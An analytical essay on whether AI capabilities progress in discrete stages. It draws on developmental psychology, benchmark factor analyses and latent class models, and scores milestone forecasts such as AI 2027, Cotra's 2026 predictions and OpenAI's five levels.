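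*Stages of Mental Development* (Toomela, 2000) summarizes the psychologist Robert Siegler's view that development is a series of partly overlapping waves, with a child using several ways of thinking during the same period. A child who is learning to add may count from one, count on from the larger number, or remember the answer, and may use all three methods in the same week. Counting from one gradually becomes rarer and remembering more common. On this view, we should report how often a child uses each method instead of naming a stage. To do this, we need to give the child many similar problems and record how they solve each one. For an AI system, we might record how often it answers from memory, reasons step by step or runs code.

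Flavell (1982), in *On Cognitive Development*, asked how consistent we should expect a mind to be. If children pass through broad stages, a child's abilities at any one time should be fairly even. Flavell gave several reasons why they might not be. Many skills may develop without helping each other or relying on anything in common. Evolution may have made some tasks easier than others, and children differ in aptitude and experience.

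But he also thought that a child's limited capacity to process information might limit how uneven her abilities become. He expected more consistency in first reactions than in what a child does next, in everyday thinking than in formal tests, and at the beginning and end of learning a sequence of skills than in the middle. He concluded that development might look more stage-like "if only we knew how and where to look".

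A mixed profile doesn't refute a stage model by itself, since the system may be moving between stages. Anyone who uses this defence should say in advance where they expect consistent results across tasks, for example in an AI model's first answers, without tools or hidden reasoning. Otherwise they could explain away any unevenness. Consistency at the beginning and end of development is also weak evidence for stages, because a system that fails every task or passes every task has an even profile under any theory.

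Toomela defends general stages by distinguishing a task from the method used to solve it. We can add numbers below ten on our fingers, but we need symbols to calculate with billions, so we can't tell from a correct answer to a small sum which method someone has mastered. By his standard, an order violation counts against a stage theory only if the later task requires a more complex mental structure. That is hard to establish for AI systems, which may reach the same answer by a method that people don't use.

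He also discusses an objection from the psychologist Charles Brainerd, who argued that stage labels can be circular. If "this child is in stage S" only means "this child does X", the label can't explain why the child does X. Calling a system an agent because it passed the agent tests has the same problem. The label is useful if it helps us predict results on tests the system hasn't taken, which depends on how closely its capabilities are correlated.

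### Evidence that AI capabilities move together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

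*Principal component analysis* (PCA) summarizes many correlations at once. It first subtracts the average score on each benchmark, and researchers usually rescale the scores so that every benchmark varies by the same amount. PCA then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The second component captures the most of what remains. If the first component accounts for 75% of the variance, a single number for each model reproduces three-quarters of the variation in the table of scores.

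When k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variance. With 12 unrelated benchmarks, that is 1/12, or about 8%. If r is 0.79, it is 81%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting high correlations between benchmarks, and we shouldn't count the two as separate pieces of evidence.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the benchmark scores behind the ECI. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. The benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights of similar size, so it amounts to general capability. A much smaller second component is borderline significant compared with random data. Models score high on it if they do well on tasks such as operating a computer but relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics.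 It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Two studies from 2026 found a larger first factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of human test scores typically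 accounts for 40–60% of the variance.

### Why models from different years inflate the correlations

Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. This produces high correlations even if strength in one skill has nothing to do with strength in another among models of the same age. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Coding |
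|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20% | 30% |
| B | 2023 | 30% | 20% |
| C | 2026 | 80% | 90% |
| D | 2026 | 90% | 80% |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and coding scores is 0.95, but within each year it is −1, because the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. Someone who used the overall figure to choose between models C and D would wrongly expect the one that is better at mathematics to be better at coding too.

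Researchers can reduce this effect by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing how far the actual score is above or below the prediction. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu looked only at *common variance*, the variation that benchmarks share, and the first factor's share of it fell from 74.5% to 59.6% in a three-factor model. The 95% interval for this 14.9-percentage-point drop includes zero, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

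The correction also removes some real progress, because newer models have better data and training. But much of the general factor remains. Models that are unusually good at one thing for their date tend to be unusually good at others.

This may be changing. Across four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, so the drop could be due to chance. Scores were also nearing the maximum, which could have lowered the share because benchmarks correlate less when nearly all models do well on them.

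### Why a general factor suggests a scale

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, we can place each model on a line and estimate its score on every benchmark from its position. Calling a model a "reasoner" would then discard information, just as calling someone "tall" tells you less than giving their height. PCA also doesn't identify boundaries between groups of models.

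A dominant first component doesn't rule out stages, however. The four invented models form two widely separated groups, and their first component accounts for 97% of the variance. To argue for stages, we would need to find gaps along the line, or show that the pattern of strengths and weaknesses changes at some point on it. The ECI has risen nearly steadily since 2024, with no obvious gap.

Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for why capabilities go together. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores today, but in the contingent world, a company that stopped investing in one ability could produce a system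 with almost any mixture of stages. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

If agents were a separate stage, we might expect tests of agents to form their own group. Four of Zhu's benchmarks represent paid professional work or multi-step use of tools. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed before the analysis. They did so only when Zhu extracted three factors, more than the rule supported. But the sample was small for this kind of analysis, so the result is not strong evidence against a separate agent factor.

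A single overall score still leaves out some information. Zhu hid each of the four benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better only with linear methods, and the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

Two larger datasets also favour a general factor plus something more specific. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted results held back from the analysis, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 models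 on 163 tasks. Using a general factor and three further factors, it predicted a new model's scores on 112 unseen tasks to within 7 percentage points on average, after the model had answered 16 well-chosen questions. A single factor predicted the scores less accurately. The extra factors are useful for prediction, but the gains are small enough that a single scale remains a good first approximation for comparing models.

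### Uneven profiles when people are the comparison

AI systems' abilities look much less even when compared with people's. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes measuring ten cognitive faculties separately. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each faculty.

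The resulting *cognitive profile* might put a system above 99% of people on reasoning and below half of them on attention. The framework predicts that such a system will struggle with some tasks that most people can do. But its published profiles are hypothetical, and it reports large gaps in the tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. It is therefore a plan for measuring unevenness and doesn't show how uneven current systems are.

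Haznitrama and colleagues did collect such evidence, from ten models and up to 11 people per test. In one task, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. People averaged 0.98 out of 1 when they could see the history of their moves. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version, even with the history. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text gave no new information about the state of the game. Like the children with the hidden sticks, GPT-5 had trouble with the format as well as the task.

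The researchers also checked whether the same versions of the tests were difficult for models and people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed a pattern similar to that of people. For the other eight models, the correlation with the human pattern was near zero or negative. These models are no longer current, and 11 people is a small sample, but overall weakness would explain a low score more easily than it would explain a different pattern of difficulty.

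A four-dimensional version of the ECI, fitted in August 2026, is more informative about recent models. It includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. One dimension isn't enough to compare people with models, because most people score almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The four dimensions are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests.

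The best models were ahead of every human group on science. On puzzles, they were probably ahead of average adults but behind every other group, and as agents they were about level with skilled generalists. These placements are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the researchers had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of ten runs of the analysis, average adults were ahead of the models on puzzles.

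### How much of the gap closed in 2026

In spring 2026, AI performance was very uneven. People could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, but the best verified AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. At about the same time, the AI record was 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics problems that hardly anyone could solve. A stage label based on the mathematics results would have been several stages ahead of one based on the games.

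Six months later, much of this gap had closed. In July, ARC Prize reported a score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 5. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the same Standard harness, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and that Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Epoch had corrected the problem set in June, so that score is not exactly comparable with the earlier 48%.

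A system can go from near failure to strong performance on its weakest tests within months, so a capability profile should state its date as well as the harness used. The size of the gap between a system's strongest and weakest results also depends on which tests get attention. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, well-known benchmarks will make AI look more uneven than a random selection of tasks would, and people will keep finding new gaps with new tests as old ones close.

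### How both findings can be true

Differences between models can be one-dimensional even if differences between models and people are not. In this invented example, three models and a typical adult take two tests:

| | Visual puzzles | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 70% |
| Model 3 | 40% | 80% |
| Typical adult | 95% | 25% |

Among the three models, the correlation is perfect and one component accounts for all the variance. But the adult scores above every model on puzzles and below every model on science, so no single ranking of all four fits both results.

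PCA first subtracts the average score on each test, which hides the models' shared weakness. The models average 30% on puzzles and 70% on science. After the subtraction, model 1 is 10 points below average on both tests, model 2 is average on both, and model 3 is 10 points above average on both. The 40-point difference between puzzles and science disappears because every model has it. A correlation between tests shows whether the same models do relatively well on both, regardless of how hard each test is for models as a group.

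Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns in the same study. They found a single factor for standard benchmarks, but the models mostly didn't share people's difficulties on the neuropsychological tests. The evidence we need for a stage label therefore depends on whether it compares a system with other models or with people. If "reasoner" means "ahead of earlier models on reasoning tests", the general factor is relevant and an ECI score may be enough. If it means human-level problem solving, as in OpenAI's document, we need human results on the same tasks, and a high rank among AI models can't replace them.

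### Four rules for one profile

Suppose we still want to give one of OpenAI's labels to a system that shows several stages. We test it in ten fields and record the highest stage it shows in each. The results in this example are invented.

| Highest stage shown | Fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovator | mathematics | 10% |
| Agent | software, data analysis, web research | 30% |
| Reasoner | law, medicine, physics, finance, history | 50% |
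| Chatbot | visual puzzles | 10% |

Four common-sense rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Result | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest capability | Chatbot | Claims that a system can do everything a stage requires | One hard or faulty test decides the label |
| Most common stage | Reasoner | A rough description of typical performance | Depends on how we divide the fields |
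| Strongest capability | Innovator | Warnings about dangerous abilities | One narrow or lucky success decides the label |
| Share in each stage | 10% chatbot, 50% reasoner, 30% agent, 10% innovator | Tracking gradual change | Gives no single stage, and also depends on the division |

A system's most common stage depends on how we divide the fields. If we split software into web applications, databases, testing and security, and the system is an agent in all four, it now has six agent fields and only five reasoner fields. Its most common stage changes from reasoner to agent, although the system is the same. Testers should therefore fix the list of fields in advance and weight the fields by something relevant, such as hours of paid work.

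As more fields are tested, a rating based on a system's weakest result can also only fall or stay the same, while one based on its strongest can only rise or stay the same. A company that wants an impressive label could test many fields and report the best result, while a sceptic could search the same results for a failure. *Levels of AGI* bases its general ratings on the level a system reaches on most tasks, which is less sensitive to a single result. Our system would count as a reasoner even if "most" meant 90% of fields.

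The choice of rule can decide whether a forecast was right. Someone who predicted "agents by 2026" could claim success under the strongest-capability rule but would have failed under the weakest-capability rule. Reporting the shares is the most informative option because we can calculate the other three results from them. It is also closest to Siegler's approach and avoids assigning a system to a stage that may not exist.

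None of these rules can show that stages are real, because they would produce a label even from random results. Recording only the highest stage in each field also hides violations of the order, such as a system that counts as an innovator in mathematics but not as an agent there. To test the order, we have to keep the result for every stage in every field.

### Estimating stage membership from the data

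Statistical models can estimate the groups instead of assuming them. In a *latent class model*, every system belongs to one of a small number of hidden classes, and each class has its own pass rate for each test. Within a class, passing one test doesn't change a system's probability of passing another. The model estimates each class's size and pass rates from the results of many systems, then calculates the probability that a particular system belongs to each class.

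Suppose it has found two classes, with these invented pass rates:

| | Reasoners (60% of systems) | Agents (40% of systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test | 80% | 90% |
| Short agent task | 30% | 90% |
| Long agent task | 5% | 70% |

A system passes the reasoning test and the long agent task but fails the short one. A reasoner would produce these results with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.028, and an agent with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.063. We then take into account how common each class is. The probability that the system is an agent is

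(0.4 × 0.063) / (0.4 × 0.063 + 0.6 × 0.028) = 0.60

If it had passed all three tests, the probability would be 97%.

In the model, a system is either entirely an agent or entirely a reasoner. The 60% probability of being an agent is our uncertainty about which one it is, not the share of the system that is agent. We should also check whether the system fits either class. Agents produce this mixed pattern only 6% of the time, whereas they pass all three tests 57% of the time. If many systems had such unlikely patterns, the classes would describe them poorly.

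The model can be checked against the data only with enough tests. Three pass-or-fail tests have eight possible patterns of results, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. A model with two classes also estimates seven numbers: the size of one class and three pass rates for each class. It can therefore usually match the data closely whether or not the classes exist. Four tests supply 15 independent numbers for nine estimates, so the model can fail to match the data.

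A latent class model may fit well only because it has cut a continuous scale into pieces. If systems vary smoothly in general ability, the model can still describe them as a weak, a medium and a strong class. The classes look like levels if the stronger class has higher pass rates by a similar amount on every test, but a stage is more plausible if the difference is mainly on one group of tests. Researchers should also check whether the classes predict new results better than a continuous scale does.

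The *Saltus* model, which the psychologist Mark Wilson introduced in 1989, puts both ideas into one equation. Its name is Latin for "leap". It gives each system a continuous ability and a hidden stage, and assumes that reaching a stage changes the difficulty of certain kinds of test question. In its basic form,

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + stage effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 0 means a 50% chance. The stage effect depends on both the system's stage and the type of question. For example, becoming an agent might add 2.5 on agent questions and nothing on reasoning questions. If the reasoning question has a difficulty of 0 and the agent question a difficulty of 2, we get:

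| System | Reasoning question | Agent question |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 0, reasoner stage | 50% | 12% |
| Ability 2.5, reasoner stage | 92% | 62% |
| Ability 0, agent stage | 50% | 62% |

The systems in the last two rows do equally well on the agent question, but one is better at everything and the other has gained something specific to agent questions. If the estimated stage effects are all close to zero, a single scale explains the results without stages. If they are large, and including them improves predictions for systems outside the original sample, the data support a change in kind.

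Saltus still places each system in a single stage, and it assumes that a stage has the same effect on every question of a given type. A system that acts as an agent in software work but not in legal work would break this assumption, just as décalage does in children. Researchers could treat software and legal questions as separate types, but each added type requires more data.

Researchers also have to decide in advance which stage each question tests. They need several questions of varying difficulty for each stage, and results for each question rather than a total score. Krumdick and colleagues' dataset has this detail for all 65 of its models, but that is few to divide among several stages, and their main analysis leaves out reasoning models. Hardy and colleagues have thousands of models, but many are modified versions of a few originals. A Saltus test of OpenAI's levels would need many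 unrelated models, including plenty near the proposed boundary, all tested on the same reasoning and agent questions with the same harness.

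## How to score a forecast built on stages

Someone who predicts reasoners in 2026, agents in 2027 and innovators in 2029 is making three claims: that the stages will come in that order, that the gaps between them will be one year and two years, and that each will arrive on its date. If the dates are right, the order and the gaps must be right too. But a forecaster can get every date wrong and still be right about the order. Here are three invented outcomes:

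| | Reasoners | Agents | Innovators | Order | Gaps | Average error in dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | | | |
| Everything a year late | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | right | right | 1 year |
| Half the predicted speed | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 | right | twice as long | 1.3 years |
| Innovators before agents | 2026 | 2029 | 2027 | wrong | wrong | 1.3 years |

The last two outcomes have the same average error, although only one of them contradicts the proposed order. We should therefore score the three claims separately:

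- *Order*: take every pair of stages and count how many arrived as predicted, how many arrived in reverse, and how many are tied because both or neither have arrived.
- *Gaps*: divide each actual gap by the predicted one. If the ratios are all about the same, the forecaster misjudged only the overall speed.
- *Dates*: ask for the probability that each stage will arrive by a given date, and calculate a Brier score. For yes-or-no events, this is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

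### A rival forecast without stages

A stage forecast deserves little credit for an order that anyone could have guessed from how hard the tasks are. It should beat a forecast without stages, based only on a smooth trend in overall capability and a list of tasks ranked by difficulty. Suppose an index of capability stands at 154 and rises by 15.5 points a year. Under the forecast without stages, AI should manage a task of difficulty 160 after about 4.6 months and one of difficulty 162 after about 6.2 months.

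The two forecasts disagree when the easier task belongs to the later stage. Suppose a simple agent task has a difficulty of 160 and a hard reasoning problem has a difficulty of 162. The trend predicts that AI will solve the agent task first. The stage model predicts the 162 problem will come first, because it assumes developers must complete the reasoner stage before they can build agents. We can use pairs like this to test whether the stages improve the forecast. The difficulty ranking could come from the success rates of older models, but not from the arrival dates.

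In January 2026, the top score on the ECI was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year. That month, Ajeya Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that it would reach 169 by the end of the year. It had reached 167 by September, but a forecaster could have come that close just by extending the trend in a straight line.

Besides the tests, thresholds and harness, a forecaster should write down in advance:

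- the probability that each stage will arrive by each of several dates
- the expected gaps, and whether they should stretch if progress is slower than expected
- the order and dates that the rival forecast gives for the same tasks
- who will decide unclear cases, and how those cases will count
- the exact wording, which nobody may change afterwards

### Milestones in expert surveys

The longest record of milestone forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In the 2016 survey, researchers estimated when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible for AI. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked which of these tasks AI had publicly achieved. He judged that it had achieved 10, compared with the roughly 9 implied by the experts' forecasts, and calculated a Brier score of 0.19 for the median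 forecasts.

He also calculated the score for other hypothetical forecasts. If the experts had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times sooner, the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27. These changes alter the dates but keep the order. He then shuffled the dates at random among the milestones, which keeps the overall pace but destroys the order, and the score was 0.31. So the experts seem to have known something about which tasks would come first.

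That comparison makes the experts look better than they were, because Levermore shuffled the dates only once. He rounded the forecasts so that 24 milestones had a 10% chance, seven had 50% and one had 90%. Forecasts like these would score about 0.27 on average across all possible shuffles. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies 9 milestones, would have scored 0.22. Levermore later changed his mind about two milestones, and the experts' score rose to 0.21. With that revision, knowing the order barely improved their score, although the rounding may have hidden some of their skill.

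AI progressed faster at writing text and code than the experts expected, and more slowly at playing games and in robotics. A forecaster who had grouped the tasks by field could have ordered them correctly within each field but wrongly across fields.

Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. When the 2016 survey asked when there would be a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty hit, the median answer was in 10 years. When it asked for the chance of this within 10 years, the median answer was 27.5%. If AI had written a hit within those 10 years, the first answer would score 0.25 and the second 0.53.

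The gaps between milestones are even less reliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the first milestone almost entails the second, yet the forecast dates are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that different framings produce substantially different results in expert surveys. If framing can create a gap of 69 years, the distance between two milestones in a survey is weak evidence about stages.

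The 2023 survey also gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching each of these nearer milestones by 2028: building a payment processing site from scratch, making a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new one, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model. Nobody can score an unmet milestone as a miss until that deadline passes.

### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes much more detailed claims. Unreliable agents appear in mid-2025, AI then gets better at coding and speeds up AI research, and during 2027 it goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says in the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the writers wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They used a separate forecast of how fast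 AI would improve itself to help space the 2027 milestones.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method in which forecasters write a concrete scenario, wait, estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario, and then adjust their expectations for the rest of it. They express the speed as a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means that progress is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. The project estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, with a range of 58–66% depending on how it combined the categories. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project trusted those figures less because seven of the 15 were about computing power.

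Behind the aggregate are very different results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 19% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | 116% |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | the scenario's intended curve | slightly ahead | 104% |
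| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | early estimates too high | well behind | 17% |

The SWE-bench figure comes from the best score, which started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the 44% for valuation and said that revenue and valuation averaged 80%, which implies 116% for revenue. The time horizon also has a second grade, because the project's first published graph contained an error, and the pace was only 66% when measured against that graph. Since the grade depends on the curve used, a forecaster who publishes two curves has to specify which one is the forecast.

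### What a single multiplier assumes

If progress runs at m times the scenario's pace, a milestone due t months into the scenario should arrive after t/m months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a milestone due after 12 months arrives after about 18.5, and one due after 24 months arrives after about 37. Changing the pace scales all the gaps by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. A single multiplier therefore estimates only speed and can't show whether the scenario got the order or the relative gaps wrong.

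We can test that assumption by calculating a separate pace for each measure. If the whole scenario is running slow, the paces should be similar. If they differ enough, the milestones will arrive in a different order. Suppose the scenario predicted a certain research speed-up after 12 months and a certain valuation after 24. At the paces in the table, the speed-up would arrive after 71 months and the valuation after 55, so the valuation would come first.

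Some of the spread, however, comes from how progress is measured. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, argued in the same discussion on Second Thoughts that the grade of 17% was harsh. The team had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, and had since lowered that estimate. Suppose forecasters think AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predict 1.5 times a year later, but the actual speedup goes from 1.1 to 1.3. The gain of 0.2 matches their prediction, but measured from their starting estimate of 1.3, the pace of progress is zero. Overestimating the starting level is a real mistake about dates, but it isn't evidence that progress is slow.

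The grade for valuation was also unstable. Within a few months, Lifland considered valuations about on trend, and revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. A company's official valuation changes in steps, when investors buy shares, so its measured pace depends heavily on the month someone checks.

Other forecasters' accuracy also varied between measures. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted results for the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) and on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems. But scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose by 47 points rather than the 27 the forecast implied, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 26 points rather than 33. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion, nearly double the forecast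 of $16 billion. Like *AI 2027*, the median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified but not for revenue. The spread is therefore probably due to more than one team's mistakes, and a forecaster should expect different capabilities to advance at different speeds.

Judging by dates can make the same scenario look better. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and called this a delay of about one month. But the scenario was only five months old at the end of August, so events took six months to get that far instead of five. That is 83% of the predicted pace, and if it continued, the delay would keep growing.

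In 2026, the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%. Part of the change may come from grading a different set of predictions, because the project dropped the benchmark scores for mid-2025, including a poor SWE-bench prediction, and the computing forecasts for late 2025. It judged the scenario's account of automated coding in early 2026 very accurate, but found that the account of mid-2026 had mostly missed. In the mid-2026 account, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, which the project thinks had not happened. This may happen late or never, and a multiplier can't distinguish between the two.

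The project also graded the qualitative claims and found most of them on pace. The predicted agents for ordering food or editing spreadsheets appeared in 2025 and struggled to get widespread use. But the scenario gave the leading company a lead of 3–9 months, and the project now thinks the lead was 0–2 months. These grades deserve less weight because the forecasters graded their own work, and phrases such as "broadly accurate" are open to interpretation.

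*AI 2027* places its most important sequence, from automated coding to automated research to superintelligence, in 2027, so none of these results tests it. A scenario can be right about the years before a proposed transition and still be wrong about the transition.

### Cotra's ten predictions

Cotra's predictions for 2026 cover several fields, so they are better suited to a test of order. For each of five categories, she chose an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored the predictions as of 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

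| Category | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | met | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | not met |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | not yet met | Make a festival-quality film of over 10 minutes | not met |
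| Designing games | Make a simple 2-hour visual novel | probably met | Make an excellent 10-hour text adventure or an excellent visual novel | not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | met in spirit |

Several of these verdicts required judgement. The model Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June, which Cotra thinks is close to what a ten-year-old would need. When asked whether an AI had organized a birthday party without anyone documenting it, Fable answered "probably" and Sol "probably not", and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. She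 was thinking mostly of the mathematics when she made the prediction, so she considers it beaten in spirit.

If we count "probably met" and "met in spirit" as met, and "unclear" as not met, then no harder task was met before its easier partner in the same category. Two pairs agree with the expected order and three are ties. This only weakly supports the order because some pairs were very unlikely to come out the other way. For example, Cotra calls the longer film "more-or-less a strict superset" of the shorter one, so those two are nearly nested thresholds.

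Pairing each of the five easier tasks with each of the five harder ones gives 25 pairs. AI has completed three of the easier tasks and has not completed four of the harder ones, so 3 × 4 = 12 pairs agree with the expected order. Two pairs violate it, because AI completed the mathematics paper before the children's party and the short video. The other 11 are ties.

The result is sensitive to single verdicts:

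| How we count | Agree | Violate | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| The paper doesn't count | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| The party counts as well | 16 | 1 | 8 |

Both violations involve the paper, so whether there are any depends on whether "write a paper" includes explaining the result clearly. The 25 pairings also come from only ten verdicts. If four of the ten tasks had been met at random, at least three of the four would have been easier ones 26% of the time, so the 12 agreements are weak evidence that Cotra's ranking of the tasks was right.

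Two violations don't contradict her probabilities, which she did not offer as a sequence. If the tasks were independent and her probabilities correct, each pairing would have a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of ending the year as a violation. In 25 pairings, we would expect one violation, 16 agreements and 8 ties. A stage model that put all the easier tasks in one stage and all the harder ones in the next would predict no violations.

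We also need to know when AI first did each task, because a later snapshot can hide a violation. Suppose AI makes the short video and organizes the party by December, and nothing else changes. A count on 31 December would then find 20 agreements, no violations and 5 ties, even though the paper came before both tasks. The tie in mathematics may also hide which task came first. Whatever its ability, no AI could have solved the 2026 olympiad's hardest problem before the contest in July, and some of the new proofs may have come earlier.

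Cotra concludes that AI is reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. Like the multiplier for *AI 2027*, that figure averages over fields that moved at different speeds. She found mathematics well ahead of her predictions, playing and designing games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. She also says she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than other tasks. If she had used vaguer real-world tasks, more of them might have been out of order.

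The wording of a task has to stay the same from forecast to scoring. In January, the harder game task was to match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*. In August, Cotra described it as matching a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. The change didn't affect the score, because the best agents she found were well below both standards, but it would have if an agent had landed between them.

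### OpenAI's levels since 2024

Early reports of OpenAI's five levels gave no dates or intervals between levels, so we can score only their order. According to Quartz, OpenAI's executives believed in July 2024 that the company was already at level 1, chatbots, and close to level 2. Putting chatbots first was therefore not a forecast and should earn no credit.

The looser thresholds below are from the wording that Fortune (2024) reported, and the stricter ones are from Bloomberg and Quartz. For each threshold, the table gives the earliest general-purpose system that is a good candidate. We have to leave out specialized systems because AlphaFold was helping biologists before ChatGPT existed.

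| Level | Looser threshold | Date | Stricter threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Converses | ChatGPT, November 2022 | the same | the same |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem solving | o1, September 2024 | Level of a person with a doctorate, without tools | September 2024 at the earliest |
| 3. Agents | Can take actions | ChatGPT agent, July 2025, or earlier | Acts for a user for several days | disputed |
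| 4. Innovators | Can aid in invention | 2023, or later if the aid must be substantial | Comes up with new innovations | mid-2026, in mathematics |
| 5. Organizations | Does the work of an organization | no clear case | the same | no clear case |

The date for reasoners relies on Altman, who spoke of o1 as level two that month. OpenAI therefore helped decide when its own forecast came true. An independent test of doctorate-level problem solving might give a later date, and a different one for each subject.

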